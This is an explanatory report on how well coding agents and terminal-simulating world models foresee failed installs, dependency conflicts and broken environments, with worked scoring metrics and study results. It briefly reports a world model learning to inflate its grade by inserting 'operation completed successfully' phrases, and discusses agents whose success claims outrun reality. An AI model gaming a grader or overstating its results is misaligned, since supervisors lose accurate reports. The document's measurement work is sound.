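# How well coding agents predict environment failures, dependency conflicts and broken installs

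## How software environments fail, and how predictions of failure are scored

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly issues commands or edits files on a computer, reads the results and decides what to do next. People give these agents whole jobs, from fixing a bug to rerunning the experiments behind a research paper, and many of these jobs start with getting somebody else's program to run. Besides its own code, a program needs the right operating system, language version, packages, drivers, settings and network access, which together make up its environment.

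People also have trouble setting up environments. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 994 software projects for testing automatic setup, cites a survey in which 63% of developers named inappropriate installation instructions as a prevalent concern. Agents have the added difficulty of seeing the machine only through the text their commands print. An agent has to judge from that text whether the next command will work and whether the machine is ready. Its supervisors often have little besides these judgements to rely on, so if the agent predicts success too often, they will tend to expect success too often as well.

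### One install, step by step

Suppose an agent has to get a small image-recognition project in Python running. The project's `requirements.txt` file lists the packages it needs: PyTorch (a library for neural networks), its companion torchvision, the numerical library NumPy, and OpenCV for reading pictures. The agent runs `pip install -r requirements.txt`. According to its manual, pip, Python's standard installer, works in four stages: it identifies the requirements, resolves the dependencies, builds packages where necessary, and installs them. Pip is not involved in importing the packages or running the program, which happen after installation.

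Setup can go wrong before pip installs anything, because a machine may have several Python interpreters, each with its own pip and packages. Developers usually give a project a virtual environment, a private folder with its own interpreter, but a plain `python` or `pip` command uses that folder only if the shell's search path points there. *SetupX* (2026), a study of agents that set up code repositories, lists a search path that doesn't point to the virtual environment as one of the faults of incomplete setups. Every package can install without error under one interpreter, but the program then runs under another and fails when it tries to import them. A related mistake is to do the right steps in the wrong order. *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (2025) includes this mistake in its error taxonomy, with the example of installing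 packages before creating the virtual environment that should hold them.

Next, pip chooses the newest version of each package that satisfies every constraint. As pip's *More on Dependency Resolution* explains, a package's own requirements are stored inside the package file, so pip has to download the file to read them, and for some packages it has to build the project first. Pip therefore makes a provisional choice, checks what that choice requires, and backtracks when two requirements clash. The general problem is NP-hard, so in practice the search time can increase sharply as the number of packages grows. If a clash has no solution, the failure appears within the same command. Pip also skips any file that its publisher has marked for other Python versions, so on an old interpreter it may never consider the newest release and may install an older one without an error. In other cases, a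 Python version mismatch makes the installation fail. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a failed installation of the project Letta, where one dependency was incompatible with the Python version in use.

Downloads fail when a server is unreachable, a connection times out or a login expires, and the command usually stops immediately. The diagnostic checklist in *DeployBench* (2026), a benchmark for deploying research software, includes searching the download logs for these errors. If a program downloads model weights on first use, the same failure doesn't appear until someone runs it.

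Many Python packages wrap code in C or C++. If the publisher supplies a ready-built file, called a wheel, pip unpacks it. Otherwise the machine must compile the code, which requires a compiler, header files and system libraries that may have to be installed outside pip. A missing compiler or header stops the install immediately and produces a long log. *EnvPilot* (2026) attributes 16% of its setup agent's 25 remaining failures to native dependencies of this kind. The agent failed to set up scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, because of a mismatch in the tools for BLAS, a standard set of linear-algebra routines. It also failed to set up the video player mpv, whose binary interface did not match the installed copy of the system library libavcodec. Mismatches between binaries can also go unnoticed during the build and appear only when the program loads the library.

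An install can also go wrong when files are copied into place. *ModuleGuard* (2024) found a package, emoca 1.0, whose dependencies include both opencv-python and opencv-python-headless. Both supply a module named `cv2`, so their files conflict, although no version requirement forbids installing them together. If an install stops halfway, pip does not roll it back. It only limits the damage by installing each package's dependencies before the package itself.

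The program then imports its packages, which can succeed even when the installation is incomplete. In *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents tried to set up 44 recent machine-learning repositories. In one, `import mmcv`, which loads a computer-vision library, can succeed while the training code fails, because that code imports `mmcv.ops`, which needs a compiled extension that matches the installed PyTorch. Two agents spent 10 and 12 minutes on this repository and built environments of more than 11 gigabytes each, but both failed because that extension was missing.

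Finally, an environment can fail when the program runs. PyTorch uses Nvidia graphics cards through CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on its cards, and the PyTorch build, the CUDA version and the card's driver must all be compatible. Wang and colleagues note that some mismatches surface only during tensor allocation, when the program first reserves memory for its numbers. Installation has finished by then, and its log shows no errors.

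### A conflict among three packages

Version conflicts deserve a worked case, since they look trivial on paper. A dependency conflict is a set of version requirements that no single choice of package versions can satisfy. The example in pip's *Dependency Resolution* uses three invented packages:

- `package_coffee` 0.44.1 requires `package_water` at version 2.4.2 or higher, but below 3.0.0
- `package_tea` 4.3.0 requires `package_water` at exactly version 2.3.1

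A Python environment normally holds one copy of each package. The requested version of the package coffee needs a newer version of water than 2.3.1, but the requested version of tea needs exactly 2.3.1, so a command that asks for both stops with the error `ResolutionImpossible` and prints the two conflicting requirements. The user can resolve the conflict by no longer requiring an exact version of coffee or tea. If the user leaves the version of tea open, pip finds tea 4.4.3, which depends on water 2.6.1, a version that coffee accepts. Sometimes no compatible combination exists, and the project needs a different package or fewer packages.

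If the request is split into two commands, coffee first and tea second, the environment can end up with coffee, tea and a version of water that coffee forbids. A user's report reposted by Lightrun describes this pattern with two requirements files. The second command replaced the shared package with a version that the first file's package ruled out, and pip printed an error about the conflict but still returned exit code 0. Pip's user researchers recommended that pip warn about such conflicts and take already installed packages into account when it upgrades others. An agent that installs packages one at a time, as agents in a loop tend to do, could easily run into this problem.

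### What an exit code of zero leaves open

A command returns a number, called its exit code, when it ends. By the convention in *3.7.5 Exit Status*, a page of GNU's Bash manual, zero means success and any other number means failure. Bash returns 127 when it cannot find the command, 126 when it finds the file but cannot execute it, and 128 plus the signal's number when a fatal signal ends the command. A non-zero code therefore gives some information about the cause. A zero means that the command finished without failing any check its programmers had written, and those checks rarely cover the rest of the machine.

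An exit code of zero may come from a command other than the one of interest. To see only the end of a long log, someone might run `pip install -r requirements.txt | tail -5`, which sends pip's output to `tail` and prints the last five lines. According to GNU's *3.2.3 Pipelines*, a pipeline returns the exit code of its last command unless the `pipefail` option is on. By default, then, the shell reports zero if pip fails but `tail` succeeds. Starting a command in the background also returns zero immediately, even if the command later fails.

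Programs differ in what they count as failure. A GitHub bug report, *pip exits with success despite incompatible constraint*, shows an older version of pip installing the packages environs 5.2.1 and marshmallow 2.6.0 together, although that version of environs needs marshmallow 2.7.0 or later. Pip printed an error message but exited with code zero, which signals success.

A setup script can exit with code zero and still leave a broken environment. *PIPer* (2025) examined 40 setup scripts that GPT-4o, by now an old model, had written in a single attempt for repositories in EnvBench. Sixteen exited with a non-zero code. Of the 24 that exited with zero, 22 left imports that a static checker could not resolve, and two produced a correct environment. The task was deliberately hard, since EnvBench leaves out every repository that a simple fixed script can set up, and the model got no feedback.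 Three of the 40 cases also involved problems with the test itself.

*PCREQ* (Lei, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports on a larger sample, with no coding agent involved. The researchers upgraded one library at a time through its later releases in 34 scientific and machine-learning projects, using a fresh environment each time, and then ran the project. In 1,955 of 2,095 upgrades pip finished without an error, but the project crashed when run after 368 of these (18.8%). Pip reported a conflict in the other 140 upgrades, yet the project ran normally after 102 of them. In one typical crash, NumPy 1.24.0 had removed the name `numpy.float`. The project never used that name itself, but it called torchvision, which did. Nearly half of the 406 crashes came from incompatibilities between libraries like this one. The researchers forced old projects onto versions their developers had never tried, and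 repaired graphics-card problems by hand, so the 18.8% is not an estimate of the crash rate for ordinary installs.

A second command, `pip check`, catches some of these failures. According to the pip manual, it returns 1 when an installed package lacks a dependency or has the wrong version of one, so it would catch the coffee and tea environment above. It checks only declared requirements, so an environment that produces the `numpy.float` crash can still pass if the version numbers agree.

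### The agent loop and four kinds of judgement

The Bash agent that Eliseeva and colleagues tested has a very simple design. The model writes a short thought and one shell command. The harness, which is the software that gives the model tools and controls when a run ends, executes the command in an isolated container and adds the output to the model's next input. This repeats until the model signals that the job is finished or the harness stops the run.

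Feedback in this loop can arrive late. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces a setup of DataHub, a project with Java, Python and JavaScript parts. At step 7, the agent installed version 17 of Node, the program that runs the JavaScript part. The install succeeded, but Node 17 ships with a version of the encryption library OpenSSL that has dropped an old hashing method the project's web interface needed. The failure appeared at step 14, in a command that was itself correct.

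The DataHub case shows four judgements that people tend to lump together as "the agent expected it to work". Before step seven, the agent could have predicted that the command would succeed, and it would have been right. After the last install, it could have judged the finished setup ready, and it would have been wrong. Before starting, it could have estimated its chance of completing the whole task, such as fixing a bug in DataHub and passing the project's tests. After the run, it writes a report, which may not match what happened. A prediction about a single command is scored against the exit code and output. A judgement about a finished setup or a whole task is scored against a verifier, meaning a test outside the agent's control, and a report is scored against the record of the run.

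When predictions about code are scored by running tests, an environment failure can cause a correct prediction to be marked wrong. In *Quality and Trust in LLM-generated Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) had models fill in missing lines of real Python projects. In about 7% of cases, the model reproduced the original line exactly and the project's tests still did not all pass, because some tests depended on network conditions or on the order in which they ran.

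### Scoring a forecast

When an agent makes a plain claim of success ("the environment is ready"), the natural measure is the rate of false success, the share of such claims that a verifier overturns. When the agent gives a probability, its forecasts can be scored in more ways. Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability of success in case $i$, $y_i$ is the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), and $n$ is the number of cases. The base rate, $\bar{y}$, is the share of cases that succeed.

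Overconfidence, in the sense of Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, is the mean forecast minus the base rate:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i - \bar{y}$$

A negative value means that the agent was underconfident. The value also depends on how difficult the tasks are. An agent that always predicted a 0.8 chance of success would have been overconfident by 0.73 on the Python half of EnvBench, where the best approach, with GPT-4o, succeeded on 6.69% of repositories. The same prediction would have been about 0.07 too high for HerAgent with the newer GPT-5.4 on another benchmark, SetupBench, where single rounds succeeded between 68.5% and 75.9% of the time.

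Because overconfidence is an average, errors in opposite directions cancel. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents that. It sorts the forecasts into bins $S_b$ of similar probability, compares the mean forecast in each bin with the share of successes there, and averages the absolute gaps, weighted by bin size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|S_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{mean forecast in } S_b - \text{success rate in } S_b\,\bigr|$$

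Calibration is what ECE measures: of the cases forecast at 70%, about 70% should succeed. The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared distance between forecast and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A Brier score is hard to interpret without a reference. Spiess and colleagues use the score of a forecaster who always predicts the base rate $\bar{y}$, which is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$. The skill score is the fraction by which a forecaster improves on that reference, and it is negative when the forecasts do worse. Small positive values can be respectable. Spiess and colleagues report that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast.

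AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that succeed than to those that fail. Take every pair of one success $i$ and one failure $j$. The pair scores 1 if the success got the higher forecast, one half for a tie and 0 otherwise, and AUROC is the average:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{+}n_{-}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{successes}}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{failures}} \Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\Bigr)$$

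Here $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the numbers of successes and failures. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is noisy on small samples. With 100 tasks, one of Kaddour and colleagues' values had a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.75.

Suppose an agent forecasts a 0.8 chance of success for each of ten installs, and four succeed. Its overconfidence is the mean forecast minus the base rate, 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4. Each success adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the Brier sum and each failure adds 0.8² = 0.64, so the Brier score is (4 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.40. A constant forecast of 0.4 would have scored 0.24. All 24 pairs of a success and a failure are ties, so AUROC is 0.5. The table compares this agent with the constant 0.4 forecast and with a third forecaster that gives 0.9 to the installs that will succeed and 0.7 to those that will fail.

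| Forecasts for the ten installs | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | +0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 for all | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for the four successes, 0.7 for the six failures | +0.38 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.0 |

Calibration and discrimination are separate properties, and a single score may not show which one a forecaster lacks. The constant forecast of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help someone with limited time choose which installs to inspect. The third forecaster has the worst ECE in the table and a Brier score above the reference value, but a supervisor who inspected every install it rated below 0.8 would catch all six failures and inspect no successful installs.

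They also differ in how easy they are to repair. Platt scaling takes forecasts whose outcomes are known and fits a logistic curve that turns each raw forecast $p$ into a corrected one:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s + b)}}, \qquad s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fit estimates a slope $a$ and a shift $b$. For the agent that always says 0.8, it changes every forecast to 0.4. ECE falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.24, but AUROC stays at 0.5 because the forecasts are still all equal. Any curve with a positive slope keeps forecasts in the same order, so it cannot improve discrimination. It works very well for the third forecaster, since it can push 0.7 down towards 0 and 0.9 up towards 1. Spiess and colleagues fitted the curve on four fifths of their data and applied it to the remaining fifth, in rotation, so that no forecast was used to fit the curve that corrected it. This guards against overfitting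 within one set of tasks, but a shift learned where 7% of setups succeed would still be badly wrong where 73% do.

AUROC can also be computed for pip by treating an install without errors as a forecast that the project will run, and an install with errors as a forecast that it will crash. In Lei and colleagues' data, 94.0% of the upgrades that ran had installed without errors, as had 90.6% of the upgrades that crashed, which gives an AUROC of about 0.52.

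## Predicting the result of a command before it runs

An agent normally expects an install command to work, but it rarely writes that expectation down in a form anyone can score. A terminal world model makes the expectation explicit. It is a language model trained to predict what a terminal will show after a command, without running the command. An agent could try a risky command on such a model first, and run it only if the predicted result looks good.

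These models offer the most direct test so far of whether language models predict success too often, but they are only a stand-in for agents. In *False Prophets*, a study of the security risks of world models, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) said they knew of no publicly available agent system that relied on such a model.

### From history and command to predicted output

Qwen-AgentWorld, which the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba released in June 2026, simulates terminals and six other kinds of environment. Its input is a system prompt (standing instructions), the commands and outputs so far, and the command about to run. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the team's report, describes the prediction in terms that amount to:

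$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\; o_{\le t},\; a_{\le t})$$

Here $c$ is the system prompt, $o_{\le t}$ is the outputs so far, $a_{\le t}$ is the actions up to and including the new one, $f_\theta$ is the model, and $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ is the predicted next output.

The system prompt may include a description of the machine. One sample prompt lists Ubuntu 22.04.3, Python 3.10.12, pip 23.2.1, the compiler gcc 11.4.0 and 41 GB of free disk space. An action consists of keystrokes and a waiting time, so the correct prediction for the same command can be different after one second than after half a minute. The model predicts the text on the screen, and the exit code if the prompt asks for it. If neither the prompt nor the history shows whether the machine has a certain library, the model has to guess.

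### How the two models learned

The Qwen Team trained its model in three stages, using more than ten million recorded interactions with real environments. The first stage trained the model to continue these records, and also trained it on specialist texts about subjects such as law and medicine. The second trained it to write out its reasoning before each prediction, using 7,094 examples, 1,580 of them from terminals. The third used reinforcement learning, which rewarded good predictions. Most of the reward came from another language model, which graded each prediction for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. A smaller part came from programs that checked whether the prediction was correct.

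Either of two details of this training could in principle tilt a model towards predicting success, a possibility discussed in a later section. First, the team skipped stretches of the records in which an agent produced garbage, got an error and tried again. Second, during reinforcement learning the model learned to raise its grade by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The team countered this with the correctness checks and stricter grading rules.

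Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team released Code World Model (CWM), which has 32 billion parameters, in September 2025. According to *CWM* (2025), the model learned from more than 120 million Python functions, with a record of how each executed line changed the local variables, and from three million runs in which an agent fixed bugs in software repositories. The team kept failed runs because it wanted the model to learn how environments behave as well as how good agents behave. The team left about half of the environment's replies out of the training objective because they varied so little.

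General-purpose models can also predict a command's result when prompted. In the Qwen Team's own benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59.2 out of 100 on terminal predictions, against 57.7 for the large version of Qwen-AgentWorld and 54.0 for the small one. These scores combine commands that worked with commands that failed, so they don't show whether the models predict success too often.

### What happened on 700 scripts

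Imgrund and colleagues studied whether an attacker could exploit a world model that vets an agent's commands, so they looked for short scripts whose results are hard to predict. They separated seven sources of difficulty: heavy computation, randomness, recent software changes, dependence on the outside world, very long output, misleading names, and instructions hidden in comments. MiMo V2.5, a free language model, wrote 100 scripts for each.

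The researchers ran every script in a container with Ubuntu 20.04 and stopped any that exceeded 30 seconds or 512 MiB of memory. CWM and the small version of Qwen-AgentWorld predicted each script's exit code and its output after 30 seconds. A prediction had to match exactly, except that an empty output also counted as correct for a script that timed out.

| Real outcome | Scripts | Qwen-AgentWorld, exit code correct | CWM, exit code correct |
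|---|---|---|---|
| Clean exit | 612 | 97% | 88% |
| Error exit | 13 | 31% | 8% |
| Ran out of time or memory | 75 | 49% | 1% |
| All scripts | 700 | 91% | 77% |

Always predicting success would have been correct for 612 of the 700 scripts, or 87%. Qwen-AgentWorld was correct on 23 more scripts than that, and CWM on 71 fewer. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that both models are biased towards predicting success.

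The bias toward predicting success looks small or large depending on the measure. The figures here assume that a model predicted success whenever it was wrong about a script that failed or ran out of resources, and never when it was wrong about a clean exit. On that assumption, Qwen-AgentWorld predicted success for 641 scripts, or 91.6%, when 87.4% succeeded, so it was overconfident by only about 4 percentage points. But it also predicted success for 47 of the 88 scripts that didn't exit cleanly, which makes it a poor warning of failure. Its AUROC is about 0.72, while CWM's is about 0.45, no better than guessing.

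The share of success predictions that are false also depends on how often commands fail. On these scripts, about 7% of Qwen-AgentWorld's success predictions would have been false. If half of all commands failed and the model kept the same error rates, about 35% would be false.

Both models were poor at predicting running time. Imgrund and colleagues reran the heavy computations with a one-hour limit and asked both models how long each would take. The models underestimated the time in 95% of cases. CWM predicted less than a second for 90% of the scripts, but 21% of them were still running after an hour. One script computed a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. Qwen-AgentWorld gave the right answer, 65533, perhaps from memory, but the real script had not finished after an hour. The study timed no builds, but an agent that underestimated a long compilation in the same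 way would start a build that its harness then cuts off.

Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exit code correctly for every script written to trick it with misleading names or hidden instructions. It did worse when the exit code depended on facts about the machine or on how long the code would take to run.

### A missing network interface and an unsupported flag

Two one-line scripts come closest to the environment failures of real setups. One looks up the state of a network interface called eth0:

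`ip link show eth0 | grep -o 'state [A-Z]*' | cut -d' ' -f2`

The container had no such interface, so `ip` printed an error. Both models predicted that the interface was up, and Qwen-AgentWorld's written reasoning was based on a "typical Linux/sandbox environment with networking". The whole line still returned exit code zero because its last command, `cut`, succeeded. A prediction of zero was correct, so the exit-code errors in the table don't include this mistake about the machine. Such mistakes may be common. For scripts that depend on the outside world, Qwen-AgentWorld predicted 87% of exit codes correctly but only 5% of outputs. Much of that gap comes from details nobody could predict, such as the current time, so the gap can't be used as a rate of false success.

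The other script ran `du -Ah` on a small file. The program `du` reports how much disk space files take up, and version 9.10 of GNU's coreutils, from early 2026, added `-A` as a short flag for a file's apparent size. Ubuntu 20.04 has an older version without the flag, so the script stopped with exit code 1 and no output. Both models predicted that it would succeed and print a size of 4.0K. Imgrund and colleagues report that both had learned about the new flag. A model that had not learned about it might have correctly predicted that `du` would reject it. The `numpy.float` crash was also a version mismatch, but there the code was older than the library.

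The researchers also describe a more dangerous case, in which a cleanup script deletes the contents of a `bin` folder inside the path stored in the variable `GITHUB_WORKSPACE`. GitHub's automated build machines set that variable, but on a machine that doesn't, the path becomes `/bin` and the script deletes system programs. A world model that predicts the result for the usual GitHub setup would classify the script as safe.

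### How much the 13 failures can support

The sample has only thirteen error exits. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted four of them correctly (31%), with a standard 95% interval of about 13% to 58%. CWM predicted one correctly, with an interval of about 1% to 33%. Both ranges are far below the models' accuracy on clean exits, so the models are probably worse at predicting error exits for scripts of this kind, but how much worse is very uncertain.

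A model can also predict a failure but get the exit code wrong, for example by predicting code 2 when the real code is 1, and the scoring counts this as a miss. This may not have been CWM's main problem, since it matched the printed output of nine of the 13 failing scripts but got only one exit code right. It seems to have predicted what these scripts print but missed that they fail.

A more serious objection is that each model gave one answer per script, with no probability. A forecaster that gives every script a 70% chance of working will always answer "success" and get every failure wrong, without being overconfident. Most of the scripts were built to finish successfully, so a model that was unsure had good reason to answer "success". The test shows that the models seldom warn of a failure, but not whether they would overestimate the chance of success if asked for a probability.

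CWM was at a disadvantage because it has no official prompt for terminal simulation and had to use Qwen-AgentWorld's. Both models also got stuck repeating themselves on scripts with very long output and never reached an exit code. When asked to simulate a script that prints "hello" a million times, Qwen-AgentWorld wrote the word 18,380 times without giving an exit code. CWM missed 74 exit codes on long-output scripts, almost all of which succeed. Across the whole test, it missed 73 on scripts that exited cleanly. These are probably nearly the same scripts. If so, CWM missed clean exits because it got stuck rather than because it predicted failure, and it otherwise predicted success for almost every script.

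The study covers two models of moderate size, neither among the strongest available. Results for newer general-purpose models, on tasks with a different mix of outcomes, make it harder to draw a general conclusion.

### Crashes in machine-learning scripts

Agents that compete on machine-learning tasks write many programs, most of which crash. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a world model with 4 billion parameters on 497,056 of these programs and their real outcomes, of which 52% were crashes and 7% were timeouts. They kept the failures in the training data because a model that learned only from clean runs would be least accurate on buggy programs.

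For each of 1,700 new programs, the model received the code, a list of installed packages with versions, an overview of the data and the time limit. It had to predict whether the program would run cleanly and, if not, name the exception, Python's term for the type of error that stops a program. Two general models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next, got the same prompt. Of the two, only DeepSeek-V4-Flash reasoned at length before answering.

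| Real outcome | Programs | MLE-World | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 525 | 95.6% | 59.6% | 43.2% |
| Crash, all types | 1,094 | 83.7% | 58.8% | 20.2% |
| Crash with an import error | 38 | 89.5% | 60.5% | 2.6% |
| Timeout or interruption | 81 | 61.7% | 21.0% | 24.7% |

The table gives the share of programs for which each model named the right outcome. All three models score higher on clean runs, but crashes are scored more strictly. A crash counts as correct only if the model picks the right one of 81 exception types, whereas a clean run has a single label.

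The programs that ran without an exception are stronger evidence that the models don't just expect success, since a model that did would get nearly all of them right. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which gave an outcome label for every program, predicted an exception for 57% of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed to predict a clean run for 40%. These models were often too pessimistic. The prompt may have encouraged that, since it reminds the model that unlisted libraries can't be imported and that missing files or columns should lead to an exception.

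MLE-World and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were worst at predicting timeouts, while Qwen3-Coder-Next was slightly worse at predicting crashes than timeouts. The models that Imgrund and colleagues tested also misjudged how long scripts would take, so predicting running time is the weakness with the most evidence in this area.

MLE-World also gives a usable confidence score, the probability it assigns to its most likely outcome. Ko and colleagues found that predictions with higher scores were more accurate. Agents that ran programs mainly when the score was low cut their execution time by 30% to 40%, with broadly similar final results. The model's accuracy depends heavily on whether it has trained on the task. Its predicted terminal output matched the real output for 77.9% of programs on familiar tasks, but for 53.3% on three unfamiliar ones.

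### Broken programs in a small language

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) also allows a direct comparison of false success and false error. Its test, PrEx, uses 491 valid programs in a small C-like language and five broken versions of each, made by changes such as adding a division by zero or using an undeclared variable. A model received the program and the language's formal rules, and had to say whether the program would run and, if not, which rule it broke.

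Most of the models' errors were false successes, where a model approved a broken program, but broken programs outnumber valid ones five to one, so rates are a fairer comparison than counts. On short programs written by people, the three strongest models each made this error between 509 and 779 times over six versions of the test, or on 10% to 16% of the broken programs. On long, randomly generated programs, the models approved 8% to 30% of the broken ones and rejected 35% to 46% of the valid ones, so they wrongly predicted failure at a higher rate than they wrongly predicted success.

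Most of the errors on short programs came when the researchers changed the meaning of familiar symbols. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, the strongest model, scored 98% to 99% on these programs under normal rules, but only 71% to 77% when pairs of symbols swapped meanings. In the swapped language an asterisk means division, so `3045 * 0` looks like a harmless multiplication but causes a fatal error. Marinov and colleagues conclude that the models rely on what they learned in training, even when given different rules. In the `du -A` script, too, familiar notation means something else (or nothing) on the machine that runs it.

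### Failures that models do foresee

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest contrary case. The researchers had seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, simulate 400 calls to software tools, such as a login service or a system for managing investment funds. They gave each model the tool's source code, the call and all the data stored before the call. The model had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data, and the researchers compared its predictions with a real execution.

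Twenty of the calls failed. Six of the seven models reproduced the exact error reply for 80% to 95% of them, and each did better on these calls than on the successful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduced it for 15%, mainly because it left out the standard wrapper around the message. In one case, though, it predicted "Workout scheduled successfully" for a call that failed. All seven models correctly predicted that the failed calls would leave the data unchanged.

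That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because there were only twenty failures and predicting no change was also a common mistake. When a call changed five or more fields, many predictions listed no changes. Even so, these errors are evidence against a general tendency to predict success. One plausible explanation is that the models had the source code, which gives the conditions under which a call fails, and the stored data, which show whether those conditions hold. The eth0 script came with no comparable information, so the models may have assumed a typical machine, where networking works. This explanation is a conjecture, because the two studies used different models and tasks.

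Liu and colleagues also found that models often predicted a call's reply correctly but its changes to the data incorrectly. Among calls that changed three or more fields, four of the models got the reply exactly right in 50% to 64% of the cases where they predicted the changes incorrectly. Models predicted the new data correctly in 36% to 72% of cases with one changed field, but in at most 4% of cases with five.

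An install is similar, since one command can change many packages and end with a one-line success message. In the example of coffee, tea and water, a model could correctly predict that pip will report a successful installation of tea but miss that pip will also replace the version of water that coffee needs.

### Why installs are missing from these tests

None of these studies measured how well a model predicts the result of an install. Several removed environment failures from their data, usually for good reasons. Imgrund and colleagues discarded every script that called a program missing from their container, which excluded ordinary "command not found" errors. Ko and colleagues dropped runs that failed because of the network, competition for graphics cards or the host machine's memory limits. The agents whose runs were used to train CWM worked in containers where the project's environment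 was already set up. In the Qwen Team's benchmark, a prediction about preinstalled software needs only a plausible version number because a simulator can't know the exact one, but the exact version determines whether many install commands work.

In the Qwen Team's sample prompt, the model must simulate `pip install torch==2.1.0` on a machine with 2 GB of free disk space and make it fail while unpacking a large file. Because the prompt specifies the failure, the model has to describe it convincingly without having to predict it.

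The closest evidence comes from the 38 import errors in Ko and colleagues' test. Such errors usually mean that a package is missing or has the wrong version. MLE-World identified 34 of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 23 and Qwen3-Coder-Next one. All three models had an accurate list of the installed packages in the prompt, so part of the task was checking the program's imports against that list. An agent on an unfamiliar machine has no such list until it runs a command to get one.

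## Judging whether a finished environment works

After the last install, an agent can test the environment instead of relying on prediction. It can, for example, import a package or start the program the user wants. How well it judges the environment depends heavily on which check it chooses, because some checks pass on badly broken environments.

### Six checks, from weak to strong

| Check | What a pass shows | What it can miss |
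|---|---|---|
| Exit code of the setup script | The script finished without reporting an error | Packages that the script never tried to install |
| Static import check | A tool that reads the code finds an installed package for every import | Packages that crash when Python loads them |
| Real import | Python can load the modules that the agent tried | Modules that the agent did not try |
| Test collection | The test framework can load the test files and list the tests | Tests that would fail |
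| Passing tests | The code works in the situations that the tests cover | Data, hardware and services that the tests skip or replace |
| Running the intended program | The program starts and produces the expected output | Other uses of the same project |

The order is only a rule of thumb, since a setup can pass a stronger check and fail a weaker one. *SetupX* describes two agents that each set up Saleor, a platform for online shops. In both environments the test framework collected 17,228 tests without an import error, yet `import saleor` failed. Test frameworks often add the project's folder to Python's search path, which may explain the difference.

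### Exit codes and static checks

Eliseeva and colleagues published their EnvBench results in March 2025. They tested two models, of which GPT-4o was the stronger. Each method produced a setup script, which the researchers ran in a fresh container. For Python projects, they then used the static checker pyright to count unresolved imports. For Java and Kotlin projects, they tried to build the project.

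When GPT-4o wrote the script in one attempt, 53% of the Python scripts and 81% of the JVM scripts ended with a non-zero exit code. The Bash agent, which saw the output of every command, cut these shares to 6% and 18%. But only 22 of its 310 Python scripts that exited with zero left no unresolved imports, and only 196 of its 547 such JVM scripts led to a successful build. For Python, feedback barely raised the number of projects that passed, from 18 with single attempts to 22.

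The Bash agent's scripts contained only commands that had returned zero when the agent ran them. Even so, 118 of the JVM scripts stopped with an error in the fresh container, possibly because a failed command can still change the machine. The script omits that command, so a later command may depend on a change the script never makes.

Static checks can also reject a good setup. Two of the researchers wrote setup scripts by hand for 30 of the Python projects. All 30 scripts exited with code zero, but only 20 passed pyright. Some projects still referred to an obsolete Python 2 module, and others chose their imports at runtime, which pyright cannot follow. So some of the agent's 288 rejected setups may have been usable. But the best automatic method passed only three times on the same 30 projects, so pyright's mistakes explain only part of the low scores.

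### Real imports and an independent inspection

*SetupX* compares quick signals of success with a thorough inspection. It tested eight setup systems on 100 Python projects from EnvBench, all with the language model qwen3.5-plus. For three specialised tools, the success rate according to the tool's own signal was 23 to 52 percentage points higher than the rate found by inspection. The gap was largest for EnvBench's agent. Pyright passed 90% of its setups, but only 38% passed when an inspector tested the imports inside the container, so at least 52 of the 90 pyright passes (58%) were false successes.

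Imports may not explain the whole gap. The 38% matches the agent's score under the whole inspection, which also covers tests and documented commands. It is also unclear which signal the 90% reflects, because the paper elsewhere lists the tools' signals as a completed container build, an exit code of zero and a status code, without mentioning pyright. GPT-4o's Bash agent had exited with zero on 94% of EnvBench's Python projects and passed pyright on 7%, so 90% looks more like an exit-code result. The newer model and an easier selection of projects could also explain some of the difference. Either way, a simple signal greatly overstated how many setups worked.

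The inspection is modelled on a trial. One language-model agent, the prosecutor, has full access to the container and is told to be sceptical. It reads the setup record, imports the core dependencies with the interpreter the setup agent configured, and tries some of the commands in the project's README. It also runs the tests and writes down specific charges with evidence, following the rule "when in doubt, prosecute". A second agent, the judge, checks each charge by running one or two commands of its own. It dismisses a charge if the evidence doesn't hold up, if the problem concerns an optional dependency, or if something outside the setup caused it. The setup fails if the judge upholds any charge.

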